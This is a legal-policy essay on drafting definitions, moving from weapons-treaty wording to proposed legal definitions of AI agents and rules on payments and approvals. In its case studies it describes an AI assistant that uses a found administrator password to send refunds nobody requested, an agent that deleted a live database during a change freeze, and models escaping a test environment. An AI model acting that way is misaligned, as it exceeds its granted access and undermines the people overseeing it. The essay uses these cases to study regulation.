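Purpose tests can exempt dual-purpose designs, depending on how the treaty qualifies the purpose. Under "sole object", a commander needs only one other purpose to avoid the rule. Under "primarily designed", the other purpose must be at least as important as the prohibited one. "Designed" without a qualifier exempts only a machine with no prohibited purpose. In an exclusion, these qualifiers broaden the treaty's coverage by narrowing the exemption. The cluster munitions treaty, for example, exempts munitions designed "exclusively" for air defence, a condition few weapons can meet. A drafter who wants broad coverage should therefore leave such qualifiers out of the prohibition and use them in the exclusions.

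Translators can change a purpose test by accident. A declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests intent. Watts (2015) recounts in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that the Hague regulations of 1899 adopted the rule, but their English translation had "of a nature to cause", which suggests effect. English-speaking lawyers then had to work out whether the new wording changed the rule.

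The ban on blinding lasers has one of the narrowest purpose tests in the table, yet it is usually considered a success. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, attributes the success of many bans partly to narrow wording, and notes that this one let armies keep lasers that dazzle people temporarily. According to Watts, no state had deployed a blinding laser when governments adopted the ban, and laser programmes at the time seem to have mainly targeted optical sensors. The gap in the definition did little damage because few armies wanted what the ban prohibited. Dual-purpose mines were different, since manufacturers were already making them.

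Capability tests tend to cover more machines than their drafters intended. The UN's "capable of" covers guns that navies have used for decades and may also cover sensors that could feed data to a weapon. Zambia's "can be detonated" covers mines that almost nobody on foot could set off. The missile regime's thresholds also cover more aircraft than its aim requires, but they do not extend to components in the same way, because a component such as a camera cannot carry 500 kg. The problem with components arises when several machines can supply the capability together.

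Exclusions work better when an inspector can measure their conditions. An inspector can count and weigh submunitions, but cannot measure whether a person disturbed a mine "intentionally". The 500-metre rule in the mines protocol is an exception, because launch distance is easy to measure but has little to do with the danger.

Governments seldom amended a faulty definition. Instead, they issued statements, wrote manuals, reinterpreted the text or negotiated another treaty. The main exception is the 1980 mines protocol, whose parties adopted an amendment that introduced the word "primarily".

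Drafters have also tried to cover future inventions. A 1907 declaration prohibited dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which would have included aeroplanes. Crootof suggests that more states might have ratified it without that phrase. But the title of the 1899 version already mentioned similar methods, and Watts records that France, Germany, Japan and Russia were parties to that version but did not ratify the later one. The more likely reason is that aeroplanes had arrived in the meantime, so the open-ended phrase now covered something these governments wanted.

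### Is autonomy a category of weapon?

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons copied the landmine campaign too closely. Landmines are a category of weapon, but they see autonomy as a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. It comes in degrees and can vary from task to task. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one and, unlike mines and blinding lasers, causes no characteristic injury. Rosert and Sauer would therefore replace the proposed ban on a class of weapons with a duty to keep humans in control of all weapons. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer considers such a duty feasible, though hard to agree on within the CCW.

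The best reply is that the Ottawa Convention already defines mines partly by function, since a Claymore is lawful or prohibited depending on what sets it off. The UN characterization also shows that governments can agree on a functional description, at least when it has no legal consequences. A duty of human control would still need a definition, because someone has to specify how much control is enough, as legislators found with automated decisions.

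Their point about degrees is harder to answer. A soldier either attaches a tripwire or does not, but a drone's software can require approval for one target and not for the next. Civilian software can work the same way, as when a user lets an AI agent send emails without asking but requires it to ask before paying a bill.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws a different lesson from landmines. It takes the CCW's 1996 protocol as a model and argues that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with restrictions than with a ban. The record on mines supports this, since all three joined the protocol and none joined the Ottawa Convention. However, the political science blog Duck of Minerva cites research finding that states comply better with comprehensive bans than with many other security treaties. Both claims can be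 true, because governments that join a ban have usually already decided that they can do without the weapon.

### Which weapons law can regulate

Crootof and Watts each looked for features that successful weapons bans have in common. Crootof lists eight:

- the weapon causes unnecessary suffering;
- it is indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- armies have another way to achieve the same result;
- the prohibition is clear and narrow;
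- earlier rules already covered similar weapons;
- the public and campaign groups are engaged;
- enough states are committed.

Watts lists six traits that affect a weapon's tolerance of regulation: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds by ordinary means, how far it upsets the balance of power, and its public reputation.

In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), Crootof objected to using the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. Crootof concluded that year that only the strength of the campaign favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already had such weapons, and some reacted faster than people could. Watts reached a similar conclusion a year later in *Autonomous weapons: Regulation tolerant or regulation resistant?*, citing uncertainty about the weapons' effectiveness as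 a main reason. The failure to agree a treaty mandate in November 2026 is consistent with both forecasts.

However, a weapon's effectiveness does not decide whether a ban on it will work. Crootof notes that chemical weapons have been useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is still among the most effective. Watts found that civil society groups could overcome governments' resistance on mines, and that limits on a weapon's use may be possible even when a ban is not. Both lists come from a small number of weapons, each with its own politics, so they explain past results better than they predict new ones.

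Only one of these fourteen features concerns the wording of the rule. Crootof gives three reasons why clear wording helps: governments know what they give up by joining, they know which research to avoid, and other states can recognise a violation. The last reason is weak for autonomous weapons. Reports conflicted over whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire by itself, and Crootof concludes that the army using such a weapon may be the only one that knows whether it can.

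Crootof also explains that the threshold for autonomy is hard to set because a low one covers weapons that governments will refuse to give up, while a high one leaves them free to use weapons that select their own targets. The researcher Nicolas Marsh, whom Crootof quotes, noticed another problem with definitions that require human-level reasoning, as Britain's former definition nearly did. Campaigners want to ban these weapons because machines cannot make ethical judgments, but a machine that met such a definition presumably could.

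These theories apply only partly to AI law, because they explain why states agree to a rule. A state can refuse to join a treaty it dislikes, but a legislature can regulate a useful and widely deployed technology without its makers' consent. Companies can still lobby, as European banks did over logistic regression, or move some of their business elsewhere.

### Should a law define AI at all?

Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope. A legal definition should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible, and it should cover neither too much nor too little. Schuett finds existing definitions of AI flexible enough but vague and far too broad. Some have also become dated. *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, a newsletter article, points out that the A* shortest-route algorithm was once advanced AI and is now a standard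 part of navigation systems.

Schuett would instead start from the risks and define the scope by technique, application or capability. One example is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning", meaning learning from labelled examples. Such a rule covers few harmless systems, but each added element gives companies another way to avoid it. Here, a police supplier could do so by changing the training method. The three verbs in the UN characterization cause the same problem. The cluster munitions treaty puts its cumulative conditions in an exclusion, so each added condition makes the treaty harder to avoid.

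One objection, which Schuett takes from the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, is that courts manage to apply many laws that use imprecise terms. Schuett replies that AI is an unusually vague term, and that leaving it to the courts only changes who has to solve the problem. This is true, but a court at least has a real product and harm to examine. Weitzel accepts that an imprecise definition can still be "directionally acceptable".

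General-purpose systems pose a more serious difficulty because they have no fixed application. Schuett acknowledges this for future systems that match people across most cognitive tasks, and suggests defining capabilities that could lead to such systems, such as "recursive self-improvement". The proposed definition is an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". If "agent" is read broadly, this definition would include a spam filter that keeps learning from its users' corrections.

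Schuett also thought in 2021 that the term AI was an "empty shell" in the EU's draft AI Act, because the annexes of techniques and high-risk uses largely determined what the Act covered. Legislators later removed the list of techniques, so the Act's scope now depends partly on the definition of AI, and a bank can dispute whether its scorecard "infers". Oxford Law Blogs' *AI or More?* (2021) had proposed applying the Act to all digital technology and sorting that technology by risk. This would have prevented the dispute about scorecards, but it would have made the list of risky uses even more important.

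Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a correct definition of robots or AI exists. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns" by writing rules about behaviour. In a passage Schuett quotes, they say traffic safety needs rules on unsafe driving rather than a rule for deciding which cars are robots. Where the law must separate robots from people or other machines, they would have courts decide case by case. They also prefer short-lived definitions written by regulators to permanent ones written by legislators. Their examples of failure include a California law on social media bots whose definition might cover a smartphone.

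*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the disarmament group Project Ploughshares, also recommends restrictions on behaviour and on how armies use new weapons. However, the verbs in such rules can be as unclear as the nouns in definitions. Diplomats gave "identify" five meanings, and Casey and Lemley themselves criticise American vehicle safety standards for assuming that only humans drive. A rule about behaviour also cannot ban a stockpile, and it cannot be used to decide which models must be tested before release, because those models have not yet behaved in any way.

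The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* takes the opposite approach by offering legislators ready-made definitions. It warns against defining robots by their physical form, because new forms will appear as autonomy improves. The history of the word "contact" supports this advice. Behavioural rules seem best for deciding who is liable after harm, but duties that apply beforehand are hard to write without definitions.

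### Where software differs from weapons

A mine usually keeps the same fuse until it explodes or someone clears it, but a software company can change every copy of its product overnight. This weakens any test based on what a product was "designed" to do, because the design may never be finished. Articles of War's *Weapons Law* page includes an article on how the technical features of AI make legal reviews of new weapons difficult. Frequent updates add to the difficulty because a review covers only the version that the lawyers examined. But updates also let a company remove a dangerous function from products it has already sold, which an army cannot do with a minefield.

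Software also comes from several makers. One company may train a model, another may connect it to a payment service, and a customer may tell it what to buy. The combination may do something none of them designed it to do. The CBU-105 raised a simpler version of this problem, which the cluster munitions treaty solved by counting only the parts that explode, but software has no comparable part. A definition that covers only complete systems may leave nobody responsible, while extending it to every contributing part could bring in ordinary software such as a calendar program.

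Engineers can measure the force that sets off a fuse, but they find out what an AI model can do mainly by trying it. A failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability, because another user may succeed by phrasing the request better or allowing more attempts. Capability tests are therefore less certain for software than for aircraft.

Reliability tests have a similar limit. The statistics used for mines also work for software, but only for the conditions tested. Users choose their own conditions, and some look for inputs that cause failures. Even with a failure rate of one in a thousand, a product used a million times a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

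The legal institutions also differ, mostly in AI law's favor. A regulator can demand design documents and records of use, which makes purpose tests and rules on human involvement easier to enforce than they are between armies. A court can also settle a disputed word. Less than six years after the GDPR took effect, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a credit score is a decision, while lawyers still disagree about "contact" after 119 years. Treaties can have stronger institutions too. Trabucco, a researcher on military law, cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example, and Crootof proposed that any broad treaty on autonomous weapons include a body with authority to interpret it.

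Dickinson (2026) writes in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers face continuous calls to "future proof" the law. Lawmakers need to future-proof a definition less than treaty negotiators do, because they can correct it later without every affected government agreeing. They can also let a regulator revise it, as Casey and Lemley recommend and as the EU has done for its compute threshold.

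## A trial definition of an AI agent, tested on examples

Most lawmakers do not yet have a definition of an AI agent to revise. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, said in 2026 that a California bill would be the first US law to define agentic AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026). The bill then stalled, so for now drafters have to start from voluntary frameworks, policy documents and unfinished bills.

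### How official texts describe agents

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. In the United States, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* promotes industry-led standards. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects these standards to influence procurement and financial supervision, which could give them practical force later.

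Three Chinese government agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May (summarised in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would let AI agents manage companies. Legislators will not consider it before 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). California's bill, SB 1106, reached the Assembly's appropriations committee, which held it on 13 August (GovBuddy's *SB 1106*, 2026).

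The table shows how these texts apply to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and plans its route, and to an AI agent that always asks its user before acting. The Singaporean wording comes from Conventus Law's summary.

| Text | Operative words | Vacuum cleaner | Agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions" for users | Arguably | Probably covered |
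| NIST | "agents capable of autonomous actions" | Covered | Unclear |
| China | "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution" | Covered | Covered |
| Delaware draft | Software that "makes autonomous decisions" and acts towards "specific, predetermined goals" without "routine human supervision" | Covered | Not covered |
| California, July text | Pursues "multistep or abstract goals", adjusts without waiting for consent, and "can act in the world" | Arguably | Probably not covered |

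The vacuum cleaner qualifies because "autonomous" sets no minimum level of autonomy. But in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributed the risks of agents to their high autonomy and "elevated permissions". The Chinese definition does not mention permissions, so it does not distinguish the vacuum cleaner from software that can log in to a bank account.

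Delaware's definition has the opposite problem because it may leave out the agents for which the committee wrote the bill. The bill is meant to let an agent run a whole business, but an agent told to run a shop profitably arguably has no "specific, predetermined" goal.

California's drafters tried twice to define an AI agent. Their June text covered only "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose outputs involve chance. The system also had to pursue multistep goals, act through things such as outside tools or accounts, and reach beyond its own network or command environment. CAIDP objected that "stochastic" described today's language models and would exempt other designs that were just as dangerous. A developer might even have avoided the law with a current model by making it always pick the most likely next word. The drafters had tied the law to a particular technique, as the drafters of 1907 did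 with the word "contact".

CAIDP's own proposal required "multiple coordinated AI agents". This follows OECD research, which uses "agentic AI" mainly for groups of agents, but it would leave out a single powerful agent. The Assembly committee wanted a definition based on what a system does. It also had reason to worry that a mistake in the definition would spread, because California's general definition of AI appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes within eighteen months of taking effect.

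The July text dropped "stochastic" and the requirement of three separate capabilities, but it added a flaw. Its list of ways to act in the world ends with "operating outside its own", with no noun after it. A court would have had to guess whether the legislature meant the agent's own network, system or environment. The Senate did not test the definition either, because SB 1106 was about data brokers when the Senate voted 39–0 in May, and its author rewrote it afterward (FastDemocracy, *Data brokers*).

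### Agency as a matter of degree

Two research proposals avoid a single line between agents and other software. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade a system on four dimensions:

- autonomy, or how far it can act without outside direction;
- efficacy, or how much it can change its surroundings;
- goal complexity, or how complicated a goal it can break down and pursue;
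- generality, or the range of roles and tasks in which it works well.

The four grades form a profile. A chess program chooses its moves without help, but it can only play chess and affects only the board. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject but has little direct effect on the world. Neither can access a bank account, yet a scale of autonomy alone would rank the chess program above the chatbot.

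Profiles are harder to use as a legal test. Five grades on each of the four dimensions would give 625 possible profiles, and a legislature would have to decide which profiles carry which duties. The legislature may not need all four dimensions. A rule against unauthorised payments depends mostly on autonomy and efficacy, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect goal complexity and generality with an agent's potential to replace human labour.

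*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. As autonomy rises, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who signs off certain actions, and finally an observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so one model can power products at several levels. It also suggests certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

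This scale is easier to turn into law because a company can state what role its product gives the user. But users may not act in the role the product was designed to give them. An approver who accepts everything unread is an observer in practice, but the agent's certificate would still show the lower level.

### A draft for illustration

The following draft takes autonomy and efficacy as its main tests. It is an illustration and not a proposal for enactment.

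1. An AI agent is a software system that can take a series of actions towards a goal without meaningful human approval of each one, and can choose at least some of them itself.
2. A system chooses an action if people did not specify it in advance, either directly or through a rule they wrote.
3. An action changes data, money or equipment outside the system. Showing something to the user is not an action.
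4. Approval is meaningful if a person who understands what the action would do, and has authority to refuse it, considers it beforehand.
5. A system can do whatever a setting available to its user allows.
6. Components that operate together are one system.
7. A system is not an AI agent if limits that its user cannot change prevent it from spending money and from changing anything except files that the user can restore for at least 30 days.
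8. The regulator may lengthen the period in clause 7. Only the legislature may make other changes.

Clause 1 is a capability test, because a regulator can learn very little from the stated purpose of a general agent. The clause uses "software system" instead of "AI system" to avoid another dispute about whether a program "infers". Some of that dispute will return under clause 2, because somebody has to decide whether people wrote the rule that a program follows.

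Clause 4 requires understanding and authority, as California's rules on automated decisions do. It sets no minimum time, since two seconds is enough to approve renaming a file but not a 400-line script. Clause 5 counts available modes, as one would for a munition that can switch between being triggered by an operator and by a tripwire.

An inspector can check the conditions in clause 7, for example by trying to make the system buy something, or by deleting a file and asking for it back on day 30. A system must meet all the conditions to qualify, as a munition must under the cluster munitions treaty. A program that tidies a folder of notes and keeps old versions would qualify. One that sends emails would not, because an email changes the recipient's mailbox and the sender usually cannot take it back.

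Clause 8 lets the regulator lengthen the recovery period but not shorten it. A longer period narrows the exemption, so the regulator can respond to new evidence but cannot weaken the law under pressure from industry. Delaware's draft gives less power to its oversight committee, which could only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Singapore can revise its framework at any time, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls it "a living document", but a text that can be changed so easily is a poor basis for penalties.

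### Five cases

**A scheduled script.** Every night a program copies a company's database and deletes backups older than 30 days. It changes data and nobody approves each deletion, but it follows a rule that people wrote, so clause 2 excludes it. Delaware's definition might include a slightly more complex script that uses how full the disk is to determine what to delete.

The result changes if the script sends 200 invoices a night to a language model and pays the ones the model accepts. Nobody specified which invoices to pay, so the draft definition covers the script and model together. That seems right, although the timetable is fixed and many engineers would hesitate to call the pair an agent. The draft also covers a thermostat that learns when its owner gets up, so a law that imposes heavy duties would need another exclusion.

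**A chatbot without tools** only shows text to its user, so it takes no action under clause 3. If the user copies a command from the chat and runs it, the user has acted. The draft therefore doesn't cover dangerous advice from such a chatbot, which is a matter for other laws. American states have passed at least a dozen chatbot laws in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

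A chatbot with web search is harder to classify. Reading a page normally changes nothing, but opening some links cancels a subscription or confirms an order. The chatbot could therefore act, at least on a literal reading of the definition, even if its maker gave it the search tool only to look things up.

**A coding agent with automatic approval.** By default the agent asks before running each command, but the user can turn this off. Clause 5 makes it an AI agent whichever setting the user chooses. If an employer locked the setting so that the agent always asks, coverage would depend on whether the employees' approvals are meaningful. An employee who approves 300 commands in an hour has an average of 12 seconds for each, which is probably too little for many of them. But the agent's developer can't control how carefully a customer's staff read the commands.

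Clause 7 works better here than one might expect. It exempts a coding agent that runs in a closed workspace with 30 days of recoverable versions, even with automatic approval on. This would give developers a reason to build such workspaces. The Assembly committee describes a Replit agent that deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes. The exemption would not have covered that agent, because the freeze was an instruction that no technical limit enforced.

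**A system built from several firms' parts.** A travel agency combines one firm's language model with another's planning software and a third's booking tool, and pays through an ordinary card service. The model only produces text, and the card service doesn't choose what to buy. No part meets clause 1 on its own, so clause 6 has to treat the parts as one system.

But clause 6 includes too much. The card service is "operating together" with the model, so it counts as part of an AI agent, even though it handles the agency's payments the same way as everyone else's. That phrase causes a similar difficulty in the UN characterization of autonomous weapons. The clause also doesn't determine which company must comply. Singapore's framework offers a simple answer by applying to the organisation that deploys an agent, whether it built or bought the agent.

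To enforce such a rule, investigators would need to know which component chose a payment. Technical standards may help. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reported in June on a Chinese identity system for agents.

**An agent that uses means nobody requested.** An assistant can read a company's shared files and prepare refunds but cannot send them. A manager asks it to clear a backlog of complaints. The assistant finds an administrator's password in an old document, logs in and sends the refunds itself.

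Under clause 5, the assistant counts as able to do only what its settings allow, and no setting allowed it to pay out the company's money. If it can take no other actions on its own, it is not an AI agent, even though it has just made the payment. The draft equates ability with permission, so it fails where a regulator would most want it to apply. OpenAI's models, which broke out of an isolated test environment in 2026, could have fallen outside the definition for the same reason.

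Nobody requested the refunds, but the definition is deliberately written so that this makes no difference. It does matter for liability, and Delaware's draft addresses it by providing that an agent "is presumed to have intended" its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A program's intent is a legal fiction, but it prevents the company from arguing that the refunds were nobody's act. A victim's chances of payment would still depend largely on the company's assets, because the bill is meant to shield the owner from liability.

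### The revised clauses and their cost

Two clauses need to change:

- Clause 5: A system can do whatever a setting available to its user allows, *and whatever it has done reproducibly in tests or in use*.
- Clause 6: Components that operate together *to choose actions* are one system. *A service that carries out orders in the same way for anyone who sends them is not part of it.*

The new clause 5 covers the refund assistant once testers can reproduce what it did. The word "reproducibly" excludes one-off events and resembles a word in the EU's 2026 ban on certain image generators. The new clause 6 excludes the card service but keeps the language model and the planning software.

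The revision's main drawback is that companies would be less certain whether the law applies to them. Under the first draft, a company could tell by reading its own settings, but under the revision, its product may turn out to be an AI agent months after release, with no change to the code, because a customer found a new way to use it. Some companies would probably remove features to be safe. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable humanlike custom agents shortly before Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect in July 2026. However, those products may have clearly fallen within the rules.

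The revision also gives companies a reason to test less, because a company that runs fewer tests will reproduce fewer problems. If an agent goes beyond its limits once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 2,300 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A regulator would need the power to order such tests or run them itself, which it would not have needed under the first draft.

Clause 6 also has a drawback. A firm could keep a risky tool out of the definition by offering it as a general service, open to all customers on the same terms. The agent that uses the tool would still be covered, but the firm best placed to block a harmful order might have no duties under the law.

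### Rules on actions, with no general definition

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by regulating particular actions. Delaware did this in a law effective from April 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a nonhuman entity, "including an agent powered by AI", may not hold a licence as a nurse or physician. Since the rule applies to every nonhuman entity, nobody has to decide whether a given product is an agent. California's legislature also favoured narrower rules. *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) describes more than 20 bills with restrictions for particular sectors.

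A rule on payments might read: "Nobody may let software send more than €500 from another person's account unless that person has approved the payment." A rule on infrastructure might require an authorised operator to approve any change that software makes to the controls of a power station. These rules are also illustrations. They still need a standard for approval, such as clause 4, but no clauses on goals, choices or components.

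Rules on payments deal well with the two cases that the first draft failed on. A payment is a single event, however many firms supplied the software behind it. The money has also moved whether the agent used a setting or a stolen password. A bank can enforce such a rule when a payment is made, without knowing what sent the order.

The payment rule also has drafting problems. It would cover a standing order for €900 in rent, unless the law accepted advance approval of payments whose recipient and amount the account holder had fixed. An agent could also avoid the limit by sending 50 payments of €490, a total of €24,500, so the limit has to apply to the total over some period. But legislators can debate such amounts more easily than the meaning of "autonomous".

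China's guidelines partly take this approach, even though they include a definition. One provision, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, separates decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may take alone. Another sets stricter controls for sensitive sectors than for entertainment and office work. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should similarly limit an agent's access to tools and data and define checkpoints for human approval, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

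The drawback is that legislators have to anticipate the dangerous actions. Rules on payments and power stations would not have applied to the Replit agent, which deleted records. Some duties also concern the system rather than any one action. SB 1106 would have required an annual inventory of the agentic AI that California's state agencies use, and officials could not compile it without knowing which systems count as agentic.

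For most serious duties, rules on actions are still better because they depend on events that someone can observe. A broad definition is good enough for inventories and similar light duties. If an agency mistakenly includes a few learning thermostats in its inventory, it wastes a little staff time, but a mistaken ban or licensing requirement could take a harmless product off the market.
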